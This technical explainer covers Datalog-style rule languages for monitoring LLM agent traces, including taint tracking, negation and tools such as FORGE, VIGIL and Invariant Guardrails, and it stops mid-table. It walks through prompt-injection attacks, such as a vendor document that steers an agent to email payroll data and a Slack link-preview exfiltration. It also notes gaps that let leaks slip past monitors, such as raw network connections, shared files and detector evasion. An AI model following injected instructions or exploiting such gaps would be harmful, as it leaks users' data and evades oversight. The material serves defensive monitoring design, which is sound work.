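# Datalog-style query languages over agent execution traces

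## An agent's run as a database

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model call tools, which are functions that read files, look things up or send email. Each run produces a trace, which is an ordered list of events. The events are messages (the user's request and the model's replies), tool calls (each with a tool's name and arguments) and tool outputs (whatever the tool returned). A trace query treats this list as a small database. To forbid a pattern of behaviour, someone writes a query that describes the pattern, and the query returns the events that break the rule.

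Much of this work uses Datalog, a query language of facts and if-then rules that Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989) presented to database researchers in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*. According to Green, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing*, the field then stalled for years because Datalog seemed to lack applications, until uses in program analysis, networking and security revived it. More recently, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog in FORGE, a monitor that decides whether an agent's next action may go ahead. They believe they are the first to apply the language to the runtime security of agents. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also translates execution traces into Datalog programs.

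### Why one call is not enough

The simplest guard checks one tool call at a time and refuses the bad ones, but many calls do harm only in combination. Palumbo and colleagues point out that sending an email is harmless when its text draws on a public document, but unsafe when the text draws on both a stranger's document and a confidential file. The call looks the same in both cases, and attackers can exploit this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites success rates above 90% for the attacks in STAC, a security benchmark for agents, and attributes them to chains of individually benign calls. A guard could forbid all outside email, but then the agent could not do much of the work people wanted it for.

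The example used from here on adapts one by Palumbo and colleagues, with a payroll file and an approval step added.

| Position | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | Asks for a summary of a vendor document, by email |
| 2 | Tool call | `read_file` on the vendor document |
| 3 | Tool output | The document, which contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address |
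| 4 | Tool call | `read_file` on a payroll file |
| 5 | Tool output | The payroll data |
| 6 | Tool call | `request_approval` |
| 7 | Tool output | The reply to that request |
| 8 | Candidate action | `send_email` to an outside address |

Event 8 is a candidate action, a call the agent has proposed but that has not yet run. It is risky because a stranger's text and confidential data had both reached the model by the time it proposed the email to an outsider. Each event looks ordinary on its own. The user asked for the vendor document and for an email, and an office agent may have good reason to open a payroll file. A guard that checked only event 8 could search the email for salary figures, but it would miss them if the model had paraphrased or encoded them.

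### Facts and rules

A Datalog fact is one row of a table, written as the name of a relation (called a "predicate" in Datalog texts) followed by values in brackets. Part of the example looks like this.

```
Call(2, "read_file").          Output(3, 2).
Call(4, "read_file").          Output(5, 4).
Call(6, "request_approval").   Output(7, 6).
Call(8, "send_email").

UntrustedInput(3).   SensitiveInput(5).   ExternalSend(8).

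DependsOn(2, 1).   DependsOn(3, 2).   DependsOn(4, 3).
DependsOn(5, 4).   DependsOn(6, 5).   DependsOn(7, 6).
DependsOn(8, 7).
```

`Call(4, "read_file")` means that event 4 is a call to `read_file`, and `Output(5, 4)` means that event 5 is the output of call 4. Ordinary logs often already link outputs to calls; the trace format in Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* does this with a field named `tool_call_id`. `DependsOn(8, 7)` means that event 7 may have influenced event 8. The labels in the middle line are inputs to Datalog, so someone has to decide, for instance, that vendor documents count as untrusted.

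A rule produces new facts from old ones:

```
CameFrom(o, t) :- Output(o, c), Call(c, t).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that event `o` came from tool `t` if `o` is the output of some call `c` and `c` is a call to `t`. The letters are variables. Each can stand for any value, but it must have the same value throughout the rule. Because `c` appears in both conditions, the rows matched from the two tables must refer to the same call. This matching is called a join. For the facts above, the rule gives `CameFrom(3, "read_file")`, `CameFrom(5, "read_file")` and `CameFrom(7, "request_approval")`. The part to the left of `:-` is the rule's head, and the part to the right is its body.

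`Call` and `Output` are base predicates, whose facts the recorder supplies. `CameFrom` is a derived predicate, which exists only because a rule defines it. Older texts call the two groups the extensional and intensional databases (EDB and IDB). Ceri and colleagues require every rule head to use a derived predicate, so even a badly written rule cannot add to the record of what the agent did. Notation varies between systems, and Krötzsch shows one rule in the syntax of eight of them in his 2025 lecture notes, *Modern Datalog*, though he finds broad agreement on what basic rules mean.

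Every variable in a rule's head must also appear in its body, which keeps the set of derivable facts finite. The rule `Suspicious(e, t) :- UntrustedInput(e)` violates this condition because `t` appears only in the head, so the rule would pair each untrusted input with every possible value of `t`.

Datalog treats any statement that is neither recorded nor derived by a rule as false. This is the closed-world assumption. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu's *Datalog*, a chapter of their 1995 textbook *Foundations of Databases*, presents it as a choice, since a missing fact might be false, true or unknown, and "false" is the simplest of the three to work with. The database above has no `UntrustedInput(5)`, so the payroll output counts as trusted whether or not anybody checked it. If the recorder drops an event, the query behaves as if the event never happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using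 LLM Agents* reports as its central finding that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the policy language can express.

### Following taint by hand

A rule may define a relation in terms of itself. Palumbo and colleagues use this recursion to follow the influence of untrusted text ("taint") through a run:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
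```

The first rule marks every untrusted input as a tainted event, and the second marks every event that depends on a tainted event as tainted too. The query engine evaluates them by applying both rules to all the known facts, adding the results to those facts, and repeating.

| Round | New fact | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Tainted(3)` | First rule, with `UntrustedInput(3)` |
| 2 | `Tainted(4)` | Second rule, with `DependsOn(4, 3)` and `Tainted(3)` |
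| 3 | `Tainted(5)` | `DependsOn(5, 4)` and `Tainted(4)` |
| 4 | `Tainted(6)` | `DependsOn(6, 5)` and `Tainted(5)` |
| 5 | `Tainted(7)` | `DependsOn(7, 6)` and `Tainted(6)` |
| 6 | `Tainted(8)` | `DependsOn(8, 7)` and `Tainted(7)` |
| 7 | none | Evaluation stops |

Events 1 and 2 remain untainted because they came before the document. The facts above list only the nearest dependencies, so taint spreads one event per round. FORGE also records a direct dependency from each model output to every message in the history that the model received. With those extra edges, events 4, 6 and 8 become tainted in round 2, and outputs 5 and 7 in round 3. Round 4 adds nothing, and the final set is the same.

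In general, for a set of facts K, let T(K) contain the base facts of K and the head of every rule whose body, after some choice of values for the variables, lies entirely inside K. Start from the recorded facts I and compute T(I), T(T(I)) and so on. Pure Datalog has no negation, so adding facts to K never removes facts from T(K), and the sets never shrink. Because rules cannot introduce new values, the sets eventually stop growing and reach a fixpoint, where T(K) = K. With eight positions available, `Tainted` can hold at most eight facts, so at most eight rounds can add anything.

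Evaluation reaches the least fixpoint containing the recorded facts, which is the smallest set that includes those facts and satisfies the rules. A larger set could also satisfy them: if someone declared all eight events tainted, both rules would still hold as if-then statements, but nothing in the record supports `Tainted(1)`. Taking the smallest set is another form of the closed-world assumption. The order in which an engine applies the rules doesn't change the result. Green and colleagues call the method above naive evaluation because every round rederives all the old facts; practical engines avoid most of that repetition.

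A second pair of rules of the same shape, starting from `SensitiveInput`, defines `HasSecret`. It begins at event 5 and reaches event 8 in round 4. The violation query then needs one line:

```
Violation(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Its only answer is `Violation(8)`.

### Negation, and the order it imposes

Suppose the company accepts such an email if somebody has approved it. The recorder adds `ApprovalGranted(7)` if the reply at event 7 is a yes, and adds nothing otherwise.

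```
HasApproval(e) :- ApprovalGranted(e).
HasApproval(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasApproval(d).

Violation(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a),
                not HasApproval(a).
```

The last line replaces the earlier violation rule. Its final condition holds when evaluation tries to derive `HasApproval(a)` and fails, which is called negation as failure. If the reply is yes, evaluation derives `HasApproval(8)` in two rounds and the query returns nothing. If the reply is no or never comes, event 8 is a violation. The rule is crude because one yes covers every later event that depends on it. `Tainted(6)` in the table of rounds points to another problem. The agent wrote its approval request after reading the injected text, so whoever answered may have been answering a misleading question.

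Every variable in a negated atom (an atom is a relation name with its arguments) must also occur in a positive atom of the same rule body. The rule `Violation(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not ApprovedBy(a, p)` breaks this condition. The rule's author presumably means that nobody approved `a`. Read literally, the rule fires if there is some `p` who did not approve it, which is true of nearly every email in a company with more than a couple of employees. According to its documentation, Soufflé, the Datalog engine inside FORGE, disallows such rules because negated atoms do not bind variables. The fix is to define an intermediate relation, `Approved(a) :- ApprovedBy(a, p)`, and use `not Approved(a)` in the violation rule. Krötzsch notes that some other engines accept the original rule and interpret it as its author intended, so rules do not always work when moved from one engine to another.

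Order matters now as well. In the first rounds nothing has derived `HasApproval(8)` yet. An engine that tested the negated atom too early could report a violation that the approval should have prevented. The remedy is to finish `HasApproval` completely before any rule negates it. Formally, a stratification gives each derived relation a level, or stratum, under two conditions:

- a relation that appears un-negated in a rule's body has a level no higher than that of the head;
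- a relation that appears negated has a level strictly lower than that of the head.

In the example, `Tainted`, `HasSecret` and `HasApproval` go on level 1 and `Violation` on level 2. The engine runs level 1 to its fixpoint, freezes the result, and treats it as base facts for level 2. Several assignments of levels are often possible, and *Negation in Datalog*, a later chapter of the same textbook, proves that they all give the same answers.

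Some programs have no stratification. Consider these two rules:

```
Trusted(e) :- Output(e, c), not Suspect(e).
Suspect(e) :- Output(e, c), not Trusted(e).
```

If event 3 starts with neither label, both rules fire and give it both labels. In the next round neither rule fires, so event 3 loses both labels, and the evaluation alternates forever. Labelling event 3 only as trusted would satisfy the rules, as would labelling it only as suspect, and nothing in the record favours one over the other. One can test mechanically whether a program has a stratification by drawing an arrow from each derived relation in a rule's body to the relation in its head, and marking the arrow if the rule negates the body relation. The program has a stratification exactly when no cycle contains a marked arrow. `Tainted` has an arrow to itself, but that arrow is unmarked, so it doesn't prevent stratification.

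### Before or after the fact, and what silence means

With negation, a new fact can remove an answer: add `ApprovalGranted(7)` and `Violation(8)` disappears. It therefore matters when someone runs the query.

An audit runs the query on a finished trace, when the whole record is available and nobody is waiting for the result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays stored runs this way so that different policies and monitors can be tested on exactly the same behaviour. But by the time an audit finds event 8, the payroll data has gone, and a replay cannot show what the agent would have done if something had stopped it.

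An inline check must return a verdict before the candidate action runs. FORGE suspends the call, waits until its database includes everything the call may depend on, adds facts about the call and the identity behind it, and evaluates the rules. A checker that does this for every tool call in the example runs the query at events 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first three times it finds no violation, so the agent continues. At event 8, without an approval, it blocks the email. Because later events are not yet available, an inline check cannot decide whether an outside email satisfies a rule that requires a log entry after it.

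Separately from timing, a rule can report violations or grant permission. The `Violation` rule reports, and its silence means "go ahead". *VIGIL* (2026) describes a checker in this style, which turns a run into a base of facts, tests each statement of the policy against it and, if one fails, returns the offending events. A permission rule works the other way round, so that an action with no rule in its favour does not run:

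```
Allow(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasApproval(a).
```

FORGE supports both. A derived `Deny` always blocks the action, and a derived `Allow` lets it proceed if there is no `Deny`. If the rules derive neither, the default chosen for the deployment applies.

Gaps in the record affect the two kinds of rule differently. If event 3 isn't marked as untrusted, the violation rule never fires and the email is sent. If the approval at event 7 is missing, the permission rule blocks an email that should have been sent, which is annoying but recoverable. Permission rules can also fail unsafely. For example, `Allow(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not HasSecret(a)` allows the email if the payroll file is missing its label.

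*Sapien* (2026) takes the permission idea furthest, using patterns over sequences of calls instead of Datalog rules. A call may run only if adding it to the calls so far gives the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows. Such a policy blocks the injected instruction unless its author allowed for a run that reads payroll data and then writes to an outsider, but it also blocks every legitimate task the author did not foresee.

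## Recording messages and tool calls as facts

The facts used so far record that event 8 is a call to `send_email`, but not where the email is going, so somebody had to work that out and add `ExternalSend(8)` by hand. A fuller schema records the details of each event, so rules can derive more of these labels.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Event(e, k, p)` | Event `e` is of kind `k` and stands at position `p` |
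| `By(e, x)` | Entity `x` (a person, an agent or a tool) produced event `e` |
| `ActsFor(x, u)` | Agent `x` works on behalf of user `u` |
| `Call(c, t)` | Event `c` is a call to tool `t` |
| `Arg(c, n, v)` | Call `c` has the value `v` for the argument named `n` |
| `Output(o, c)` | Event `o` is the output of call `c` |
| `Status(o, s)` | Output `o` reports success or an error |
| `DependsOn(e, d)` | Event `d` may have influenced event `e` |

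The `Call`, `Output` and `DependsOn` rows for the payroll example stay as they were. The new rows are:

```
Event(1, "message", 1).   By(1, "dana").
Event(2, "call", 2).      By(2, "assistant").
Event(3, "output", 3).    By(3, "files").
Event(4, "call", 4).      By(4, "assistant").
Event(5, "output", 5).    By(5, "files").
Event(6, "call", 6).      By(6, "assistant").
Event(7, "output", 7).    By(7, "approvals").
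Event(8, "call", 8).      By(8, "assistant").
```

Arg(2, "path", "vendor/offer.txt").
Arg(4, "path", "hr/payroll.csv").
Arg(6, "question", "Send the summary?").
Arg(8, "to", "audit@outside.example").

Status(3, "ok").   Status(5, "ok").   Status(7, "ok").

ActsFor("assistant", "dana").
```

The text of messages and outputs could go in a further relation, which the rules here do not need.

Palumbo and colleagues sort the facts that FORGE uses into three classes. Event facts describe what happened, provenance facts describe which events may depend on which, and domain facts describe the surroundings, such as file classifications, user roles and known recipients. Domain facts come from outside the run. With a few of them, rules can derive the labels that somebody previously had to supply:

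```
VendorFile("vendor/offer.txt").   PayrollFile("hr/payroll.csv").
InternalAddress("dana@company.example").

UntrustedInput(o) :- Output(o, c), Arg(c, "path", f), VendorFile(f).
SensitiveInput(o) :- Output(o, c), Arg(c, "path", f), PayrollFile(f).
ExternalSend(c)   :- Call(c, "send_email"), Arg(c, "to", a),
                     not InternalAddress(a).
```

An address missing from `InternalAddress` may cause a harmless email to be blocked, while a file missing from `PayrollFile` can leak.

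`ActsFor` rows must come from a source other than the agent, since an agent that could write them could claim to work for anyone. In FORGE, the code around the agent passes along a credential, such as a login token or a client certificate, and the policy engine verifies it before creating any facts about the user.

### Choices that change the answers

A Datalog relation is a set, so adding a row twice has the same effect as adding it once. If the recorder left out identifiers and wrote `Sent("dana@company.example", "Done")` for each email, two identical emails would leave one row, and a limit of one email per task would not trigger. The recorder also couldn't match each output to the right call. Invariant Labs' trace format gives every call an `id`, but the ids in its examples all start from "1", so a database of several runs also needs a run identifier.

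Agents need identifiers, just as events do. FORGE's policy for MALADE, a system in which several agents look for links between drugs and health outcomes, requires each new session of an agent to obtain its own approval. A recorder that stored only the agent's name could not support that rule.

**Nested arguments.** Tool arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format in which a value can contain lists and further named values. Datalog values are flat. One solution is to write a row for each innermost value and use the path to it as the name:

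```
Arg(8, "to.0", "dana@company.example").
Arg(8, "to.1", "audit@outside.example").
```

A rule that tests only `to.0` would miss the outside address here. Storing list items in their own relation, with rows such as `ArgItem(8, "to", 1, "audit@outside.example")`, lets a rule check every item. FORGE instead lets rules read arguments through foreign functions such as `tool_arg(a, "to")`, which are ordinary code that the engine runs while it evaluates a rule. Rows make some joins easier, because a rule can find two calls that share a value without naming the argument that holds it.

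**Parallel calls.** A model can request several calls in one message. If the assistant had asked for both files at once, calls 2 and 4 would share a position and each would depend on event 1:

```
Event(2, "call", 2).   Event(4, "call", 2).
DependsOn(2, 1).       DependsOn(4, 1).
```

A recorder that linked every event to the previous line of the log would write `DependsOn(4, 3)` instead. `Tainted(4)` would follow, wrongly implying that the injected text led the agent to open the payroll file, which the agent had requested before seeing the text. The email at event 8 would still be a violation, because the model had received both outputs by then.

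**Refused and failed calls.** A refused call still belongs in the trace, but a rule about emails sent should not count it. Adding a row such as `Refused(8)` is better than deleting the call, because the agent reads the refusal and may try something else. Separating refused calls from completed ones also affects measurements. AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, counts some attempted calls as successful attacks even if FORGE blocked them. Without those calls, one policy's attack success rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%.

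A tool call can also succeed and return an unfavorable result. `Status(7, "ok")` means that the approval tool worked, whatever answer it returned. A security scanner can run without error and report a serious flaw. FORGE's policy for a coding agent therefore checks the scanner's output for the text "PASS". As published, that test would also accept a failing report that quotes a variable called `DB_PASSWORD`, so a separate field for the result would be safer.

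**Facts from classifiers.** Some conditions depend on what a text means. In another FORGE deployment, separate assistants for one person's private life, manager, project team and client can question each other. One rule uses a language model to check whether a reply from the private assistant gives reasons for the person's absence. It blocked a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and allowed a second attempt that gave only free and busy times. Palumbo and colleagues accept that a missed detection is a privacy breach, and they leave the model's error rate under attack as an open problem. One precaution is to store each judgement as a row, with the version of the model that made it. An audit can then rerun the rules on the same judgements without querying the model again, which might produce different ones.

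### Comparing a log with an event graph

The simplest way to say that one event could have influenced another is that it came earlier:

```
Before(d, e) :- Event(d, _, p), Event(e, _, q), p < q.

Alarm(a) :- ExternalSend(a), UntrustedInput(u), Before(u, a),
            SensitiveInput(s), Before(s, a).
```

The underscore stands for a value that the rule does not use. In the original run, `Alarm` gives the same answer as the dependency-based `Violation` rule without the approval condition. One agent did everything in that run, so whatever came earlier had also reached the model.

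Now split the work between two agents. Dana's message goes to both. A mailing agent reads the vendor document, asks for approval and proposes the email. Meanwhile a payroll agent reads the payroll file for a separate part of the request, and its output goes nowhere else. The log has the same eight events in the same order, but the dependencies are different:

```
DependsOn(2, 1).   DependsOn(3, 2).   DependsOn(6, 3).
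DependsOn(7, 6).   DependsOn(8, 7).        // mailing agent

DependsOn(4, 1).   DependsOn(5, 4).        // payroll agent
```

`Alarm(8)` still holds because positions 3 and 5 both come before 8. This is a false alarm, since the mailing agent never received the payroll data. With the graph, `Tainted` holds for events 3, 6, 7 and 8, but `HasSecret` holds only for event 5, so the violation rule matches nothing.

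The position rule could count only outputs returned to the agent that sends the email. That would fix this case but miss a leak in which the payroll agent summarises the file in a message to the mailing agent. A query over the graph would find this leak by following edges from the payroll output to the message and from the message to the email.

FORGE's graph rests on a happens-before relation, modelled on the one that Leslie Lamport defined for distributed computer systems. Event v happens before event w, written v ≺ w, in any of these cases:

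- the same entity produced v and then w;
- the entity that produced w had already received v;
- v is a tool call and w is its output;
- a chain of such steps leads from v to w.

Two events are concurrent if this relation does not order them. In the two-agent run, events 5 and 8 are concurrent, regardless of their positions in the log.

Happens-before is still slightly too broad as a record of influence. Suppose the file system counts as one entity, and the payroll agent had read its file first. The payroll output would then happen before the vendor document, and so before the email, although no payroll data passed between them. FORGE's stored edges avoid this particular mistake because the recorder adds an edge only from events that went into producing the new one:

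| New event | Events it depends on |
|---|---|
| Response from a model | Every message in the history given to the model |
| Tool output | The event that started the call, and any messages the tool read as input |
| Message passed between agents | The inbound message |
| User's message | The latest message in the user's view of the conversation |

Palumbo and colleagues call the last of these a convention, because a person may write something that doesn't depend on the agent's last reply. With this convention, the taint rules above would count a new instruction from Dana as tainted if she had just received a tainted reply.

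### Extra edges and missing edges

These may-depend edges record possible influence. FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it cannot tell which parts of a long history shaped a reply. For example, an agent might open the payroll file in the morning to answer a question, then email a summary of a vendor's brochure to an outside address that afternoon in the same conversation. FORGE records that the email may depend on both documents, so the rule blocks it even if it contains nothing from the payroll file.

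Extra edges can cause stronger blocking where a dependency counts against an action, as with taint, but they can wrongly allow an action where a dependency counts in its favour. Palumbo and colleagues describe extra edges as conservative because of the first effect, but their coding-agent policy is also open to the second. It lets the agent push code to a shared repository only after a passing scan covers every edit, and a scan covers an edit if the scan depends on it. Any scan requested later in the same conversation has the edit in its history, so it counts as depending on the edit. The published rule ignores the scan's arguments, so a scan of one clean file would cover edits to all the others, unless the tool always scans everything. The `HasApproval` rules have the same weakness.

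With a missing edge, taint stops spreading and the rule returns nothing. FORGE covers only the channels where its recorder is installed, and Palumbo and colleagues name raw network connections as one route around it. Shared storage is a less exotic example. If the payroll agent writes its notes to a file and the mailing agent reads them, the edges in the table connect the second agent's read to its own request, but they don't connect it to the earlier write. Extra rules can supply the link:

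```
Flows(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, d).
Flows(o, w) :- Output(o, r), Call(r, "read_file"),  Arg(r, "path", f),
               Call(w, "write_file"), Arg(w, "path", f), Before(w, r).
```

The taint rules would then follow `Flows` instead of `DependsOn`. This works only if both agents spell the path the same way. In the deployment with four assistants, Palumbo and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each assistant its own memory files and making the assistants communicate through one monitored tool.

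### Reducing different calls to the same kind of event

A schema is less useful if it records the same action under many names. For example, an agent might read a file through a dedicated tool, a shell command or one field of a larger request. *VIGIL* describes a step that converts these into one type of event with four fields: the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a shortened record of its output. To find the arguments in shell commands and scripts, the system uses a catalogue of common commands and parses the script's code.

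When the system's developers removed the recovered arguments and kept only the actions, the share of violations the system caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. In many of the additional cases it missed, the verdict depended on a path, a mode or a target.

VIGIL then treats the resulting facts as a complete account of the run. Its main example is a driving system in which one step estimates the camera's motion and a later step uses the estimate to find moving objects. The policy requires validation of the estimate before anything uses it. The recorded run validates the final result but never the estimate. VIGIL checks its policies with a constraint solver instead of Datalog, but the requirement is easy to write in the notation used here:

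```
Checked(c, v)  :- Call(c, "warp"), Arg(c, "transform", v),
                  Call(k, "validate"), Arg(k, "target", v), Before(k, c).
Violation(c)   :- Call(c, "warp"), Arg(c, "transform", v),
                  not Checked(c, v).
```

The shared variable `v` ensures that validating some other object does not count. Everything else depends on the claim that no matching `validate` event exists. The absence of such an event from the facts proves this if the record is complete, but if the record might have gaps, the validation could have happened without being recorded, and a checker can report only that it found none.

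The main evaluation used 152 runs, 72 of which broke a policy stated in the agent's tool documentation. Two of the comparison systems, AgentSpec and Progent, decide on each action as the agent proposes it.

| Checker | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

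The developers selected and labelled these runs themselves, looking for violations that span several events. On two public benchmarks where a single call is usually enough to identify the violation, VIGIL beat the next-best system by at most 0.3 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The large gap in the table is therefore evidence about multi-step rules in particular.

In a separate test on 216 runs with published tool packages, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the developers confirmed 34 as violations. One package, from the software company Databricks, included an instruction to stop if the Databricks command-line program was older than a certain version. The agent's check did not return a suitable version, but the agent ran commands anyway. Here too, the violation is the absence of a successful check before the commands.

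A solver can miss violations when the facts omit what happens inside a tool call. In one run, the agent called a script named `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those steps. The trace recorded only the call to the script, so the solver could not detect the violation.

### When a language model writes the facts

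Code can copy a tool's name from a log, but it cannot easily determine the purpose of an email from a conversation. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes each event with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes values from a fixed vocabulary, such as "public" or "confidential" for the sensitivity of data. Some values come directly from the trace, and a small language model fills in the rest from the text. The model is instructed to use only what the event supports and to write "unknown" otherwise.

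An explicit "unknown" is more informative than a missing row, which Datalog would treat as "not sensitive". With a row such as `Sensitivity(5, "unknown")`, a rule can prevent the agent from emailing anything whose sensitivity nobody has established.

The model can fill in a field wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues state that their guarantees begin after this step, when the rules always return the same decision for the same finished record. If the model labels confidential data as public, the rules will use that wrong label every time. The model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so an injection could target the labels instead of the agent.

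VEPA also revises its rules as people report mistakes, and it makes no decision where no active rule applies. By the end of the tests, its rules covered between 80% and 89% of new events on three benchmarks. On the covered events, its F1 scores were 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, which were 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative, respectively. These scores measure the model's labels and the rules together, so they do not show how many errors came from each.

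### When the trace lacks the deciding fact

Even a perfect record of a run may not contain enough to judge it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder holds three files with harmless names. One of them, "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that only HR and management may see. Nothing in the request, the folder listing or the tool outputs reveals this. The violation becomes visible only when a rule can join the call to domain facts:

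```
Violation(c) :- Call(c, "share_files"), ArgItem(c, "files", _, f),
                Arg(c, "to", p), Audience(f, "hr_only"),
                not MaySeeHR(p).
```

To see how often agents make such mistakes, Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a set of 60 cases that invite a policy violation and 60 similar safe ones. The tools return ordinary business data with no confidentiality labels or revealing folder names. They ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all 120 cases and reviewed the 600 traces by hand. The models broke policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs. Models that lack the necessary information would be expected to fail about this often, and the instructions also told them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions.

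Putting the general rules in the prompt reduced the violations to 122 of 300, although the models still could not see which files or people the rules applied to. The violation rate varied from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. A filter that searched visible text for things like salary terms and dollar amounts was right in 96% of the cases it flagged but caught only 40% of the violations.

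Wu and Gong then gave a checker called Sentinel the missing facts as a graph of contacts, documents, projects and groups. Sentinel treats a proposed call as a change to this graph. It makes a temporary copy, adds an edge to it for each flow of data to a recipient, and tests the copy against seven conditions, for instance that every recipient is still active. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification. On the reviewed traces, Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 actual violations and wrongly blocked 5 safe runs. In 10 of the 37 violations it missed, Sentinel asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong did not count as catching the violation.

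Wu and Gong acknowledge that this setup is favourable. They wrote the cases, the graph and the conditions, and made sure the graph held every fact the cases needed. A real company would have to collect those facts from its staff directory, document system and other records, and keep them current.

The researchers also tested the graph with random people and documents removed. Recall was 100% with the full graph, but averaged 86.8% with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half left. No safe case triggered a block at any level, so a company that watched only for complaints about wrongly blocked work would not notice the drop in recall. Some entries mattered much more than others. Removing the most connected outside contact lowered recall by 23.3 points, while 8 of the 26 entries that the researchers classed as critical made no difference when removed alone. Someone filling in the domain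 facts could therefore start with the outside contacts and documents that come up most often.

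## Writing a violation rule in Invariant Labs' language

Invariant Labs, which spun out of ETH Zurich in 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities*, 2025), built a small language for writing violation rules. The rules look like Python, and many translate into Datalog almost line by line.

The language first appeared in a research prototype. In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) described an analyzer that reads an agent's trace before each tool call and returns an error if any rule matches. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback from a spreadsheet and send the summary back over Slack. One piece of feedback contains an instruction to include a link whose address holds an encoded copy of the document. Slack fetches linked pages to show previews, so the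 attacker's server receives the document before anyone clicks. The researchers carried out this attack on two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed the vulnerability. Once the agent has read a spreadsheet or document, their rule forbids Slack messages with previews switched on.

The README of Invariant Labs' *Invariant Security Analyzer* (2024) lists the language's inspirations as Datalog, Python and Rego, the policy language of the cloud tool Open Policy Agent. The company's blog post *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (25 July 2024) mentions only Open Policy Agent.

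In 2025 the company turned the analyzer into a product called Guardrails, enforced by a proxy called Gateway. The proxy runs between the application and its model provider, or between the application and its MCP servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools). A developer directs requests to Gateway's address and includes the rules in a request header. Gateway evaluates the rules before and after each request, so it can stop a proposed call before the application runs it. Developers can also call the rule engine from their own code. Version 0.3.5 of the *Invariant Guardrails* package offers a `Policy` class that uses the company's hosted service and a `LocalPolicy` class that runs on the developer's machine, for companies that want to keep their traces in-house.

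### The parts of a rule

Here is a short rule:

```
raise "No email to the press" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    call is tool:send_email({ to: r".*@press\.example" })
```

The text after `raise` is the error message, and the indented lines are conditions joined by "and". Balunović and colleagues define a rule as a pair (V, C) of variables and conditions. The rule applies to a trace t₁, …, tₙ if some assignment f maps each variable in V to an element of the trace so that every condition in C is true, which is also how a Datalog rule body works.

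**Typed variables.** The line `(call: ToolCall)` means "there is some tool call, named `call` from here on". The available types are `Message`, `ToolCall` and `ToolOutput`. If a rule declares two variables, the analyzer tries every pair, including pairs where both variables refer to the same event. A rule against sending two emails would fire on a single email unless another condition required the two calls to be different. A rule that declares an output variable cannot fire on a trace without outputs, even if the rule never uses that variable.

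In version 0.2.0, described in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, tool outputs and messages were separate types. In the current data model, a tool output is a kind of message, so `(msg: Message)` should now match outputs too, and an old rule may match more events after an upgrade.

**Tool patterns.** The expression `call is tool:send_email({...})` tests the tool's name and any arguments listed in the braces. A value can be a constant, a regular expression (a text pattern, marked here with `r`) or a content class such as `<LOCATION>`. According to Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls*, the pattern ignores arguments that it doesn't list. If an argument contains a list, a variable can range over the items. For example, `(m: dict) in call.function.arguments.emails` tries each email in turn, which avoids checking only the first recipient.

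The `:=` operator defines a named predicate, a condition that several rules can use. Inside a rule, it stores a value, as in `sender := output.content.sender`.

**Detectors** are library functions that examine text. Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* lists detectors for personal data, passwords and other secrets, prompt injections and copyrighted code. A Python parser also lets a rule forbid generated code that calls `eval`.

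Some detectors are classifiers and make mistakes. Balunović and colleagues gave an existing injection detector five lines of customer feedback, and it flagged a harmless line that contained a token and labelled the only real injection as safe. They concluded that a defence should restrict what the agent may do rather than try to recognise attacks. But the sample rule on the page for version 0.3.5 blocks an email only if a detector gives an earlier web page an injection score above 0.7, so an attacker who gets past the detector also gets past the rule. Without the detector condition, the rule would block every email after a web visit, whatever the page said, including many legitimate emails.

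### The payroll rule, line by line

The rule below covers the payroll example, leaving out the approval step for now.

```
outside_email(c: ToolCall) :=
    c is tool:send_email({ to: r"^(?!.*@company\.example$).*$" })

raise "Outside email after vendor text and payroll data" if:
    (v: ToolCall) -> (vtext: ToolOutput)
    (p: ToolCall) -> (pdata: ToolOutput)
    vtext -> (mail: ToolCall)
    pdata -> mail
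    vtext.tool_call_id == v.id
    pdata.tool_call_id == p.id
    v is tool:read_file({ path: r"^vendor/.*" })
    p is tool:read_file({ path: r"^hr/payroll.*" })
    outside_email(mail)
```

The regular expression in the predicate matches any text that does not end in `@company.example`. The arrow requires the event on its left to come before the one on its right. The translation uses the relations from the schema above and a regular-expression test, `match`, which plain Datalog lacks.

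| Line in the rule | Datalog |
|---|---|
| `raise "..." if:` | `Violation(m) :-` |
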